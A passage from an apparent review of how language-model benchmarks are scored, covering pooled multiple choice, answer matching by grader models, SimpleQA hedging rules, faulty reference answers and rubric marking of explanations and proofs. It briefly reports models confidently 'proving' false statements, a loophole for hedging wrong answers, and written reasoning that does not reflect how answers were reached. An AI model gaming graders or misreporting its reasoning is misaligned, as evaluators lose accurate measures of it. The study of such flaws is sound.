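A model that recognises the right answer should find it in either list, as long as no other option in the pool is also correct. Eltahir and colleagues therefore treat the accuracy a model loses to pooling as the part of its score that came from ruling out a few wrong options, and call it elimination credit. All 18 models they tested lost accuracy on all eight benchmarks. The table covers seven of the benchmarks, and its last column gives the Spearman correlation between the models' rankings on the ordinary and pooled tests.

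| Benchmark | Material | Elimination credit (percentage points) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | long passages | 3.2–23.8 | 0.97 |
| RACE | school reading tests | 3.4–25.8 | 0.87 |
| MMLU-Pro | text, by subject | 1.2–20.7 | 0.96 |
| GPQA | text, by subject | 1.2–15.0 | 0.94 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | medical images | 2.5–8.0 | 0.73 |
| MMMU-Pro | images | 6.4–17.5 | 0.65 |
| Video-MME | video | 5.2–13.7 | 0.82 |

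On QuALITY, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 95.5% to 92.3% and Qwen2.5-7B from 70.4% to 46.7%, so the gap between the best and worst models nearly doubled. Rankings changed little on text, and the changes were mostly between models with close scores. For example, gpt-oss-120b was 3.5 points ahead of Gemma 3 12B on the ordinary test and 2 points behind it on the pooled one. Rankings changed more on images and video. InternVL3-8B dropped from fourth to last of nine on MMMU-Pro, where most models already had similar scores.

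A longer list of options might lower scores just because it is harder to handle. To check this, Eltahir and colleagues kept the questions, the right answers and the length of the list the same, but replaced every distractor with the right answer to a question from another group. The table gives average accuracy.

| Options | QuALITY, five models | MMMU-Pro, seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multiple choice | 75.8% | 39.5% |
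| Pooled | 59.6% | 27.7% |
| Pooled, unrelated distractors | 84.2% | 79.8% |

With unrelated distractors, the models did better than on the ordinary test, so a long list alone does not explain the drop in scores. The long list could still have lowered scores slightly, with the easy distractors hiding the effect. The control also shows how much a score depends on the distractors. On MMMU-Pro, the same models scored 28% or 80% on the same questions, depending on the wrong answers offered.

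The very low odds of guessing every answer correctly apply only to a model whose choices don't depend on the content of the options. On QuALITY, between 82% and 97% of the models' choices were among the four options originally written for the question, compared with 20% for random picks. A model that can match options to their questions, but cannot answer any of the questions, is effectively choosing among four options each time, so its odds are 1 in 1,000. This may be why Gemma 3 12B, which scored 31.1% on GPQA with four options, still scored 29.9% with twenty. A model with very little knowledge can therefore earn a small elimination credit.

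Larger groups make the test harder mainly because more answers have to be right at once. When the group grew from three questions to six, the share of groups that Qwen3-32B got completely right fell from 35% to 9%, while its accuracy per question fell only from 70% to 64%. If each answer were independently right at those rates, the model would get about 34% of three-question groups and 7% of six-question groups completely right.

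Some pooled options answer more than one question. Three screening models flagged 7.5% of the QuALITY questions for this reason, and leaving out the affected groups raised Gemini 3.6 Flash's share of perfect groups from 52% to 56%. Pooling also doesn't force a model to read the passage. On RACE, models without the passage kept 57% of their accuracy on the ordinary test and 63% on the pooled one. Eltahir and colleagues switched off reasoning or kept it to a minimum, so their results do not show how much pooling would lower the accuracy of reasoning models, which are the best at using options.

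The pool can also test whether a model detects that an answer is missing. The researchers deleted two of the five right answers from each QuALITY group and told the models that they could reply "none". Gemini 3.8 Flash still answered 17% of the questions whose answer was gone, and seven of the eight models with public weights answered 87% or more. When each question instead had its own list that included "none of these", every model answered fewer of the unanswerable questions, but ten of the eleven also wrongly chose "none" more often when the list contained the answer.

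### Why the answer's presence cannot be repaired

Examiners can correct for answer position, make blind guessing nearly worthless and replace weak distractors. Pooling also makes it less useful to eliminate wrong options. But all these repairs still show the model the right answer, which it may recognise without being able to produce it. Pooling is even designed to let a model that recognises the right answers keep its score.

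Questions that leave out the right answer avoid this problem, but the model then only has to reject the options it sees. Showing the options only after the model has given its own answer comes closest to testing whether it can produce one. By then, the examiner has a free-text answer and could mark that without showing the options.

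## Marking short answers against a reference answer

Exact matching rejects correct free-text answers whose wording differs from the reference answer. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) found that exact matching missed 42% of the correct answers in its test.

### Why comparing words fails

Some programs instead give partial credit for shared words. BLEU and ROUGE, two widely used scores of this kind, count the words and word sequences that a reply shares with the reference answer. Suppose the reference answer to the medical item is "The probability of illness is about 9.2%". The common wrong answer, written as "The probability of illness is about 90%", shares six of its seven words with the reference, so it would score far higher than the correct reply "Roughly one in eleven", which shares none.

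BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so it can recognise synonyms, but it has a similar weakness. In *MinosEval*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how well several methods reproduced human rankings of six model replies to the same question. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. On Chinese exam questions, tau was 0.11 for BLEU, 0.05 for one version of ROUGE and 0.13 for BERTScore, compared with 0.55 for a language model that ranked all six replies together. Many of these questions need answers longer than a name or a number, so the figures may differ for short answers.

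Bad marking can also distort conclusions about things other than accuracy. Feng and colleagues used exact-match marks on 141 answers to choose rules for adjusting a model's stated confidence. They judged the rules by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). The chosen rules improved this score by 0.239 when it was calculated from the exact-match marks, but made it worse by 0.103 when it was calculated from human marks. Exact matching had marked correct answers wrong, so rules that lowered the model's confidence in those answers scored better.

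### How answer matching works

In answer matching, the tested model answers without seeing the options, and a grader model compares its reply with the reference answer. In Chandak and colleagues' version, the grader sees only the final answer, not any reasoning. It outputs 1 if the reply contains at least as much information as the reference answer, however it is worded, and 0 otherwise.

A reply may be more specific than the reference answer, so "Labrador" matches "dog", and it may add other correct answers. The grader's instructions tell it to check only for a match and not to assess whether the reply is correct. For a numerical reply r and reference answer a, the relative error must be below 1%:

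|r − a| / ((r + a)/2) < 0.01

The table applies these instructions to the medical item, with 9.17% as the reference answer.

| Reply | Relative error | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 9.2% | 0.3% | accepted |
| 1 in 11 | 0.9% | accepted |
| about 9% | 1.9% | rejected |
| under 10% | – | rejected, because it gives less information than the reference answer |
| 9% or 90% | 1.9% for the closer figure | rejected |

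The result depends on how precisely the examiner writes the reference answer. If it is 9.2% instead of 9.17%, the error of "1 in 11" rises to 1.2% and that reply fails. If the examiner copies the reference answer from the multiple-choice version, where the right option is 9%, even a reply of 9.17% fails. A language model used as the grader might overlook such small differences or treat them as rounding, but then the mark depends on how lenient the grader is.

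The last reply fails only because 9% is too imprecise. A reply of "9.2% or 90%" would be harder to mark, because the instructions allow extra correct answers but don't mention extra wrong ones. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could gain marks by giving vague or multiple answers.

### How well the marks agree with a trusted standard

Chandak and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on competition problems from a collection called MATH. The table shows how well several methods agreed with the rule-based program on the hardest of these problems.

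| Method | Agreement with the program (Scott's pi) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, with reference answers | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3, with reference answers | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-V3, without reference answers | 0.72 |
| Multiple-choice version of the problems | 0.26 |

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, almost 400 times as many as the small Qwen model, but without the reference answers it was a much worse grader.

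Two of the researchers independently marked the MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond answers, and their marks served as the standard. For MMLU-Pro, they took 800 questions spread across subjects and gave 200 each to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B. All four models answered all 198 GPQA Diamond questions. The researchers rated on a five-point scale whether each reply matched the reference answer, whether the question was specific enough without its options and whether the question had only one correct answer. They kept the 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA Diamond questions that met the last two conditions.

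When given reference answers, even the small Qwen3-4B agreed with a human marker almost as well as the two human markers agreed with each other. Graders without reference answers did worse. When DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini graded this way, more than 80% of their errors were wrong answers marked as right, so such graders make the tested models look better than they are.

The human markers also relied on the reference answers, so if a reference answer was wrong and a grader that hadn't seen it accepted the correct answer, the comparison counted this as the grader's error. The markers also used the same 1% tolerance for numbers as the graders, which made agreement easier. The results therefore show that models can replace people in comparing answers with a reference, but not that the reference answers are right.

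Free-text testing cost no more than multiple choice even with the large DeepSeek-V3 as the grader, and could cost less with the smaller Llama 4 Scout. These costs exclude the work of preparing the questions. On GPQA Diamond, each human marker spent about five minutes per question, or more than 16 hours in total, although this included marking the replies.

### Turning multiple-choice items into free-text items

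Answer matching requires questions that make sense without their options and have only one correct answer. Many multiple-choice questions don't meet these requirements. Some refer directly to the options, and others rely on them to show how specific the answer should be.

Chandak and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rate the roughly 12,000 MMLU-Pro questions on whether they could be answered without options, and about 5,500 passed. The human markers then rejected 307 of the 800 they examined. Applied to the whole benchmark, these two steps would leave somewhat more than a quarter of the questions. On GPQA Diamond, 64% of the questions survived. The selection also raised the share of science and mathematics questions, because they more often have a single answer, and sharply reduced the numbers of law, psychology and history questions. A score on the remaining items is therefore weak evidence of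 how well a model knows law.

Some developers filter by a simple rule, such as rejecting any question with wording like "Which of the following" (*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, 2026). Others rewrite the items, which can keep more of them. For *IndustrialKnowEval* (2026), a test of industrial knowledge, a language model converted 1,050 items using the correct options and each question's source passage. The new question must not hint at the answer or its range, and the reference answer must contain only information from the passage. If the original item had several correct options, the new question states how many points the answer needs. *Calibrated?* (2026) keeps the description of the patient and rewrites only the final sentence, for example as "What is the most likely pathology associated with this patient's disease?"

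*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) combines the two approaches. It turns an item into an open question only if the item can be answered from the text alone. Where the options are combinations of statements, the model must list all the correct statements instead of choosing from a few ready-made combinations.

The medical item needs only a small change. Adding "Give the answer as a percentage to one decimal place" would rule out the answers "not very likely" and "under 10%" without hinting at the result. The examiner would also have to replace the reference answer of 9%, which is rounded to a whole number.

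### Several correct answers and hedged answers

Examiners can avoid many marking problems by writing questions for free-text answers from the start. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI. Its rules require every question to have one indisputable answer that will not change. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" breaks this rule because both "Chicago" and the name of their law firm are correct, so the question has to ask for the city or the company. One SimpleQA question had an ambiguity that was harder to spot. It asked when John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at a Canadian exhibition, but the car had been there in both 2014 and 2015.

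If a question has several correct answers, the examiner has to list them all as reference answers, or the grader will reject some correct replies. If a question has several parts, the examiner can mark each part separately. *JFinBench* (2026), a Japanese financial benchmark, does this when a question asks for each heir's inheritance tax.

Models also hedge, and a mark of right or wrong treats "I don't know" the same as a confident mistake. SimpleQA therefore has a third mark, "not attempted", for replies that neither give the full reference answer nor contradict it. Its main score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly, using their harmonic mean. If C is the share of all questions answered correctly and A the share attempted, the score simplifies to

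F = 2C / (1 + A)

If two models get the same number of answers right, the one that attempts fewer questions scores higher. In 2025, Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5% of the questions in a revised version of SimpleQA and got 19.2% of the total right, for a score of 28.3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted 96.9% and got 27.8% of the total right, but scored almost the same, 28.2%. If the grader had marked another 10% of Claude's replies as incorrect instead of not attempted, Claude's score would have fallen to 26.4%.

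Graders often find it difficult to tell incorrect answers from questions not attempted. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean counterpart of SimpleQA, reports that under the original grading instructions, the grader marked irrelevant answers, unjustified refusals and garbled text as not attempted. Adding examples of such replies to the instructions raised the grader's agreement with human experts on this distinction from 75% to 98% for one model's replies.

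Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) revised SimpleQA in *SimpleQA Verified*. To find unclear grading rules, they had the grader mark each reply ten times with a lot of randomness. They then read the replies whose marks varied most, many of which hedged, gave approximate numbers or added information to a correct answer.

The researchers changed two rules in response. Under one of them, a reply that gives several candidate answers without committing to one now counts as not attempted. For the medical item, "9.2% or 90%" would therefore be not attempted, whereas under the original definitions it would be incorrect because part of it contradicts the reference answer.

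They also replaced the general rule for numbers with an acceptable range for each question. Small counts must be exact, medium-sized quantities may be off by about 1%, and very large ones by about 5%. This change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same questions. For the medical item, an examiner could write "9.2% (acceptable range: 9% to 9.3%)", which would accept 9%, 9.17% and 1 in 11.

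The new instructions still have a gap. In one example, the reference answer is 120,000, and "100k" counts as incorrect but "around 100k" counts as not attempted. A model could therefore avoid a penalty by putting "around" before a wrong number, although under another rule in the instructions a hedged wrong answer is incorrect.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 very difficult questions from nearly 1,000 experts. About three quarters require a short written answer, and the rest are multiple choice. OpenAI's o3-mini extracts the final answer from each reply, compares it with the reference answer, and marks it correct or incorrect. The grader must reject ambiguous answers such as "9% or 90%". It may accept numbers within "a small margin of error", but the instructions don't define that margin, so it is up to the grader whether 9% is close enough to 9.17%.

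### When the reference answer is wrong

In one item from SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, Jake brought 6 balloons to the park and then bought 3 more there. The question is how many he brought. The reference answer is 9, but the correct answer is 6. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports errors like this in fifteen benchmarks. A grader that follows its instructions will reject 6 and accept 9. The instructions for Humanity's Last Exam forbid the grader to argue for any answer other than the reference.

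Wei and colleagues kept a SimpleQA question only if two people had independently given the same answer. A third person then answered 1,000 of the questions. The grader marked 56 of those answers wrong, and the researchers examined each one. The grader was mistaken in 15 cases, the third person was mistaken in 13, and the remaining 28 revealed faults in the questions or reference answers. The researchers therefore estimated that about 3% of the items were faulty.

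The grader's 15 mistakes are 1.5% of the 1,000 answers but 27% of its rejections. Almost all the answers were right, so even a low rate of false alarms produces a large share of the rejections, as in the medical item, where most people tested are healthy. In a separate check of 300 model replies, split evenly between the three marks, the researchers disagreed with the grader only twice.

Wrong reference answers also become more common when developers keep only questions that models get wrong. Suppose 3% of the reference answers are wrong and a model correctly answers 90% of the other questions. The model will answer 9.7% of all questions incorrectly and be marked wrong on another 3% because of the reference answer, assuming it never gives the same wrong answer as the reference. Questions with wrong reference answers then make up 3/12.7, or almost a quarter, of those it fails.

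Haas and colleagues found more problems in SimpleQA than Wei and colleagues had estimated, perhaps because they preferred questions that three leading models had all missed when they shortened the benchmark. Of the 1,218 questions remaining after that step, they removed 145, or 12%, because the question was ambiguous or sources disagreed about the answer.

Humanity's Last Exam selected even more strictly for difficulty: a question with a short written answer was eligible only if every model used for screening failed it. Reviewers did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. After removing or revising many doubtful questions, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public reference answers. In a sample from biology, chemistry and health, the figure was 18%, or 25% if one reviewer's objection was enough. Some of these disagreements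 are not errors in the reference answers, because some answers rest on an old paper or on laboratory experience that a reviewer may not have.

Later audits also found many problems. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from the exam and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. Other questions depended on an unstated convention. One question about metal fatigue required assuming a maximum number of load cycles. One million and ten million are both standard choices, but only ten million led to the reference answer.

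In the largest audit, *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined all 2,500 items. They approved 668 without changes, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions affected only the printed solution, which plays no part in marking. Faulty final answers were usually wrong, and less often incomplete or badly formatted. One question asked how often a large language model would accept words proposed by a draft model if the two models were identical. The reference answer was less than 100%, because of small numerical differences between computer operations, but in theory the rate is exactly 100%.

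GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14.4% to 52.5% on the text-only items whose question or answer the researchers had revised, and from 33.4% to 43.3% on all text-only items. If scores on the other items stayed the same, the revised items would be about a quarter of all text-only items.

After correction, GPT-5.2 did better on the revised items than on the exam as a whole. The original selection probably explains part of this, because an easy question with a wrong reference answer would have looked too hard for the models. Zhai and colleagues also used answers from leading models to find and check errors, which may have made them more likely to correct items in the models' favour.

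Errors can also come from software. In one benchmark of tax calculations, the program that produced the reference answers ignored an instruction to keep a certain amount from falling below zero. According to *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), fixing this mistake changed 27 of the 300 answers.

Agreement between models can help auditors decide which answer keys to check. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical multiple-choice questions, Claude Opus 5.5 checked 612 answer keys, most of them for questions that the leading models disagreed on or that all twelve models tested got wrong. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published answers, upheld 125 of its objections. On 94 questions, no model gave the published answer but at least eight chose the same alternative, and 59 of these questions were among the 125. Excluding all 125 raised every model's accuracy by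 two to three points and barely changed their ranking. No person checked these judgements, so some of the objections may reflect mistakes that the models share.

Feng and colleagues propose a grader that relies less on the reference answer. It accepts any reply that matches the reference and checks other replies against evidence found by searching for the question. Its average of two error rates, for accepting wrong answers and for rejecting right ones, was 7.7%, compared with 11.2% for the best of eight traditional graders. The grader can accept a correct answer when the reference is wrong or incomplete, but it would still accept a wrong answer that matches a wrong reference.

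### Tasks that do not suit matching

For some tasks, checking an answer directly is easier than comparing it with a reference answer. Suppose an examiner asks for a disease rate, a detection rate and a false-alarm rate that together give a person who tests positive exactly a 50% chance of being ill. The reference answer might be 10%, 90% and 10%. Infinitely many other replies are also correct, including 50%, 80% and 80%, which describes a useless test. The examiner can check any of them with a one-line calculation using Bayes' theorem, so comparing them with the reference answer would be pointless.

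Chandak and colleagues give a similar example from graph theory, the task of drawing a network in which the shortest path between two points has a given length. Many networks qualify, and a program can quickly measure the path in any of them. Chandak and colleagues also exclude translation, summarisation, programming and mathematical proofs from answer matching. Graders can test code by running it, but they need a rubric to mark a summary.

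A model that states a fact correctly in a short answer may still get it wrong in a longer text. ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, asked 16 models for the same facts in separate short questions and as parts of longer requests. The answers often differed. A model might, for example, give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked for it alone but not when writing about his life. In the longer replies, accuracy also depended on a fact's position and on whether the model had got the preceding facts right.

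## What an explanation shows beyond a correct final answer

Suppose a model answers the medical question with "9%, because the test wrongly flags 9% of healthy people". The figure is right, but the reason is wrong because the model has only copied the false-alarm rate. The reply is still marked correct in multiple choice. It also passes answer matching if the reference answer is 9%, because the grader compares only final answers. Greater precision would not solve this. With a reference answer of 9.17% and a tolerance of 1%, the grader should reject both this reply and one from a model that calculated correctly and then rounded to 9%.

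### Four kinds of reply

A reply's final answer can be right or wrong, and its reasoning can be sound or faulty. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Sound reasoning | Faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right result | "9 of the 98 people who test positive are ill, so about 9%" | "9%, because the test wrongly flags 9% of healthy people" |
| Wrong result | "9 of the 98 people who test positive are ill, so about 11%" | "90%, because the test detects 90% of cases" |

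The model that wrote 11% understood the problem but divided 98 by 9 instead of 9 by 98 in the last step.

Multiple choice separates these replies badly. A model that calculates 11% will not find that figure among the options and may well pick the nearest one, 9%, in which case three of the four replies get the mark. Short-answer marking separates right results from wrong ones, but copying the false-alarm rate gets the same mark as a correct calculation, and a slip in division gets the same zero as a confusion between two probabilities. With an explanation, a marker can tell all four replies apart if the result and the reasoning get separate marks.

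Right answers with faulty reasoning seem to be common in small models. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) analyses 10,734 pieces of reasoning from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Depending on the model, 50% to 69% of the right answers came with reasoning that scored below 0.8 on the researchers' scale, though these figures depend heavily on that cutoff. Qwen2.5-7B had the highest rate, perhaps because it writes more and so has more chances to make a mistake. A wrong remark that doesn't affect the result is less serious than copying a figure from the question.

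A wrong answer can follow mostly good reasoning. *Shape of Thought* (2025) describes a model's reasoning as a sequence of steps, many of which may be correct even if the final answer is not. Reasoning can therefore be more or less sound, and whoever grades it has to decide which errors count.

### An experiment with graduate economics problems

In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) tested 38 models on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, marking results and reasoning separately. Each problem had one verified answer and a full worked solution. Half of the prompts included an extra passage, typically about 37 words long, that looked relevant but did not affect the answer. In the medical item, for example, the passage might mention that 85% of patients find the test painless. Half of the prompts also ended with "Provide a complete explanation." Each problem therefore came in four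 forms, and every model answered each form five times, for a planned total of 45,600 replies. Akimitsu could score 45,402 of them.

Another model, Grok 4.3, graded the replies using the reference answers and worked solutions. When the prompt asked for an explanation, Grok separately marked whether the final answer was correct, whether the reasoning matched the worked solution, and whether the answer followed from the reasoning shown, which Akimitsu calls coherence. A second model regraded 2,750 of these replies and agreed with Grok on 97.6% of them.

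| Form of the prompt | Final answer correct | Reply contains an explanation | Reasoning correct | Answer follows from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request, no extra passage | 55.2% | 61.2% | – | – |
| No request, extra passage | 43.6% | 55.3% | – | – |
| Explanation requested, no extra passage | 62.2% | 93.2% | 57.9% | 85.9% |
| Explanation requested, extra passage | 49.1% | 92.4% | 45.9% | 84.6% |

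Akimitsu gives no averages for reasoning and coherence in the first two rows because the models that explained their answers unprompted may not be typical.

In the third row, the models gave the correct final answer 4.3 percentage points more often than they gave correct reasoning. Replies without any explanation could account for nearly all of this gap, so it may not show how often the models reached right answers for the wrong reasons. These replies made up 6.8% of the row, and Akimitsu counted their reasoning as incorrect. If 62.2% of them had the right final answer, the same share as among the replies as a whole, they would contribute 4.2 points.

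The true number of right answers with faulty reasoning may be higher than the difference, because replies with sound reasoning and a slip at the end offset some of them. The grader may also have rejected valid solutions that differed from the worked one. On the other hand, it marked the reasoning and the final answer together, so a correct answer may have made it more likely to accept the reasoning. Overall, the experiment gives little evidence that models often solve such problems by a wrong method. This is plausible because the problems take several steps, and few wrong methods would lead to the right answer by chance.

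The extra passage had a much larger effect. When the prompt requested an explanation, the passage lowered the share of correct answers by 13 points and the share of correct reasoning by 12. Coherence dropped only slightly, possibly by chance. The passage misled models about equally whether or not they reason by default.

In the last row, 84.6% of the replies were coherent but only 49.1% had the right answer, so at least 35.5% were coherent and wrong, which is about 70% of all the wrong replies. A marker who checked only whether the answer followed from the reasoning would have passed them. An explanation is therefore useful evidence only if the marker also checks whether its starting point and steps are correct.

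Asking for an explanation also raised the models' accuracy by about 6 points on average, both with and without the extra passage, probably because writing out the steps helps a model solve the problem. The request made replies about 10% longer for models that reason by default and about twice as long for the five models that have no separate reasoning mode and can only work through a problem in their visible text.

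Adding "explain your answer" to the medical item may therefore change the model's reply from 90% to a correct calculation. The explanation shows how well the model does when asked to explain, which may be better than what a user gets by asking only for the figure. To find out how often right results come with faulty reasoning, an examiner should mark both the answer and the reasoning in the same reply, as Akimitsu did, instead of comparing a short-answer test with a separate test of explanations.

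The experiment tested only language models, and in a single field, so it does not show whether the extra passage would have misled economics students less. Akimitsu keeps the problems private to prevent models from training on them, so other researchers who want to check that every passage is irrelevant have to request the problems.

### Proofs and final answers in mathematics

A mathematical proof is an explanation in which every step must follow from what came before. Many competition problems ask for both a result and a proof. If the task is to find the largest number with some property, a model may guess the right number after trying small cases, but a proof has to rule out every larger one.

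*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) tests how often a correct final answer comes with a valid proof. The researchers had models write full solutions to 112 problems from MathArena, a collection of recent competition problems that programs normally mark by the final answer alone. They kept the solutions with correct final answers. Judges who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, or reached the last stages of selection for it, then assessed whether each proof was correct.

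Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar accuracy on final answers. When Dekoninck and colleagues also required a valid proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 8% of its accuracy, while o3 lost almost 30% and had a correct proof for just 59.5% of its answers. The researchers estimate that a single judge misgrades about 5% of proofs. Mistakes at that rate could explain more than half of Gemini's loss but very little of o3's. An invalid proof does not always mean that the model used a bad method, because it may have had a good reason to believe the result and left a gap in the argument.

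These models are now old, and newer ones write proofs much better. The best model released before the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad scored just under 5% on it, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a report from the MathArena team. On the 2026 contest, GPT-5.5 scored 98.2%. In July 2026, a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first to earn a perfect score at the IMO, as Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. The best models of the previous year had scored 35 out of 42. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) applied a rule that gave no points to a proof that left out an essential step, and Claude Fable 5 still solved all six IMO problems.

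Models now also prove results that mathematicians had been unable to prove. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large set of them on October 6, 2026, and Palazzolo, in *How OpenAI Beat Math*, counted 722 papers in the release. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude later proved the Riemann hypothesis, as AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* page records. Their proof is written for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal argument, so no grader has to judge whether the argument is valid. But a formal proof may do little to help a reader see why the result is true, and no comparable program exists for checking a prose explanation of the medical item.

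Models with similar final-answer scores can differ widely on proofs. In spring 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 82.3% on MathArena's final-answer problems and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3%, but on proofs for the USA Mathematical Olympiad, GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47.0%. The two sets contain different problems, and six olympiad problems are too few to rank models reliably, though a 48-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

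The gap was also large in research mathematics. For *IMProofBench*, which they have since updated with newer models, Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) collected 77 problems from working mathematicians. The mathematician who wrote each problem marked the solutions without knowing which model had produced them. GPT-5.4 gave complete solutions to 49% of the problems but scored 75% on short-answer follow-up questions. The correlation between the two scores was 0.51, so one accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other.

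One of the problems asks for a formula for the number of graphs of a certain kind, given a whole number g, and the follow-up questions ask for the values when g is 3, 8 and 10,000. The models could write and run programs, so a model might answer the first two follow-up questions correctly by counting the graphs, without finding the formula.

### Explanations learned by heart

One objection to relying on explanations is that a model can write a good one without working anything out. Many textbooks explain the medical test puzzle, so a model may have learned the explanation along with the puzzle. The models in the potemkin experiment had similarly learned definitions of concepts they could not use.

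A fluently written proof can still be wrong. The MathArena team altered statements from recent mathematics papers to make them false and asked models to prove them. Claude Opus 4.6 claimed to prove about 95% of the false statements, and GPT-5.5, which did best, claimed to prove about 28%. When Schmitt and colleagues' graders found a mistake, it was often a single false claim that the model had presented confidently, for example as a "well-known result". Style can also mislead graders. *QEDBENCH* (2026) describes a model grader that approved flawed proofs because they seemed coherent. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), which rated the quality of proofs, Gemini 3 Flash's ratings rose when the researchers included solutions that reached the right answer without justifying it.

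The best response is to change the problem so that the familiar explanation no longer fits. In the version of the medical question with a 0.1% false-alarm rate, most positive results are correct. A model that has only learned that positive results are mostly false when a disease is rare will give an explanation that is clearly wrong.

Akimitsu's problems have a similar advantage, because in their current form they don't appear in any public source. The models could not have recited the solutions word for word, yet they reasoned correctly in 57.9% of their replies when the prompt asked for an explanation and included no extra passage. They may have remembered standard methods and applied them, but examiners also mostly ask students to choose a known method and apply it correctly to a new case.

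### Explanations that do not match how the model got its answer

A model may also reach an answer in one way and explain it in another. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, describes the school method of carrying after adding two numbers differently. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) examines derivations that suddenly jump to the right answer after steps that don't lead to it. When the researchers asked models for the final answer without any written reasoning, the right one was often among the most probable candidates, especially on problems where the model's reasoning had contained such a jump.

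Luck is unlikely to explain the correct answers, since some of the problems have a thousand possible answers. The researchers conclude that the models had probably memorised the results. A model might also do part of a calculation internally without writing it down. In either case, the written derivation did not produce the answer.

Models sometimes settle on an answer only while they write out their reasoning, though. In *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026), researchers cut off models' reasoning at different points and had the models continue from there. The later the cut, the larger the share of continuations that ended in the original answer, with a jump at the point where the model first tried out a possible solution. The models had therefore not settled on an answer at the start. The researchers still caution that the written reasoning does not establish how the models compute their answers.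 Many current models also reason in a hidden channel first, and the marker sees only an explanation that the model writes afterwards.

An explanation may not show how the model found its answer. How much this matters depends on what the examiner wants to know. A published proof rarely records how the mathematician found the result, and mathematicians don't generally consider it worse for that. Similarly, a correct explanation of the medical item is evidence that the model can produce a correct argument, even if it found the figure by other means. A correct argument is enough for a student who wants to understand the result.

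A doctor who needs to know whether a model will calculate the next figure correctly can't rely on its explanation alone, because the mechanism that writes the explanation may not be the one that does the calculation. An examiner can test this by giving the model more cases and checking whether its results agree with the method it described.

### Right answers without an explanation

A model that gives no explanation may still understand the subject. In Akimitsu's pilot runs, GPT-5.5 often answered a request for an explanation with a single word or number, after several hundred tokens of hidden reasoning. Akimitsu counted such replies as failures because they did not do what the prompt asked. That rule is reasonable for marking the visible reply, but failing under it is weak evidence that a model doesn't understand, since the hidden reasoning may have been sound. People can also be very good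 at something they can't explain, and if understanding is practical mastery, as Brandom holds, that ability is enough for understanding.

A missing explanation should therefore count as missing evidence, not as proof of a misunderstanding. One correct figure is also weak evidence that a model understands the subject, as the copied 9% shows. An examiner can learn more from short answers by asking the same question with different figures, such as the false-alarm rate of 0.1% that exposes the copying. But to choose such figures, the examiner has to think of the wrong methods in advance, whereas an explanation can reveal a mistake that nobody expected.

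## Marking explanations with a rubric

A grader has to find any mistakes in an explanation and decide how much each should lower the grade. The quickest way is to read the whole reply and give it one overall grade, such as 7 out of 10. Another is to score the replies to every question on the same general criteria, such as accuracy and clarity. The examiner can also write a separate rubric for each question. For the medical item, a general criterion might be "the reasoning is correct", while a question-specific one might be "the reply works out how many healthy people test positive".

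Question-specific criteria help most when the grader is unsure of the answer. A grader who would wrongly accept 90% as the answer to a question about a medical test can still check whether the reply mentions healthy people who test positive. The criteria give the grader some of the examiner's knowledge, but the examiner has to write new ones for every question.

### A rubric for the medical item

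Suppose the question ends with "Explain your answer", and three models reply as follows.

- Full explanation: "Of 1,000 people, 10 are ill and 9 of them test positive. Of the 990 healthy people, 9% test positive, which is about 89. So 9 of the 98 people who test positive are ill, or about 9.2%."
- Copied figure: "About 9%, because the test wrongly flags 9% of healthy people."
- Arithmetic slip: "Of 1,000 people, 10 are ill and 9 of them test positive. Of the 990 healthy people, 9% test positive, which is 81. So 9 of the 90 people who test positive are ill, or 10%."

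The rubric in the table has five yes-or-no criteria worth one point each.

| Criterion | Full explanation | Copied figure | Arithmetic slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows that ill people are a small minority | yes | no | yes |
| Works out how many ill people test positive | yes | no | yes |
| Takes 9% of the healthy people to find the false positives | yes | no | yes |
| Divides the ill people who test positive by everyone who tests positive | yes | no | yes |
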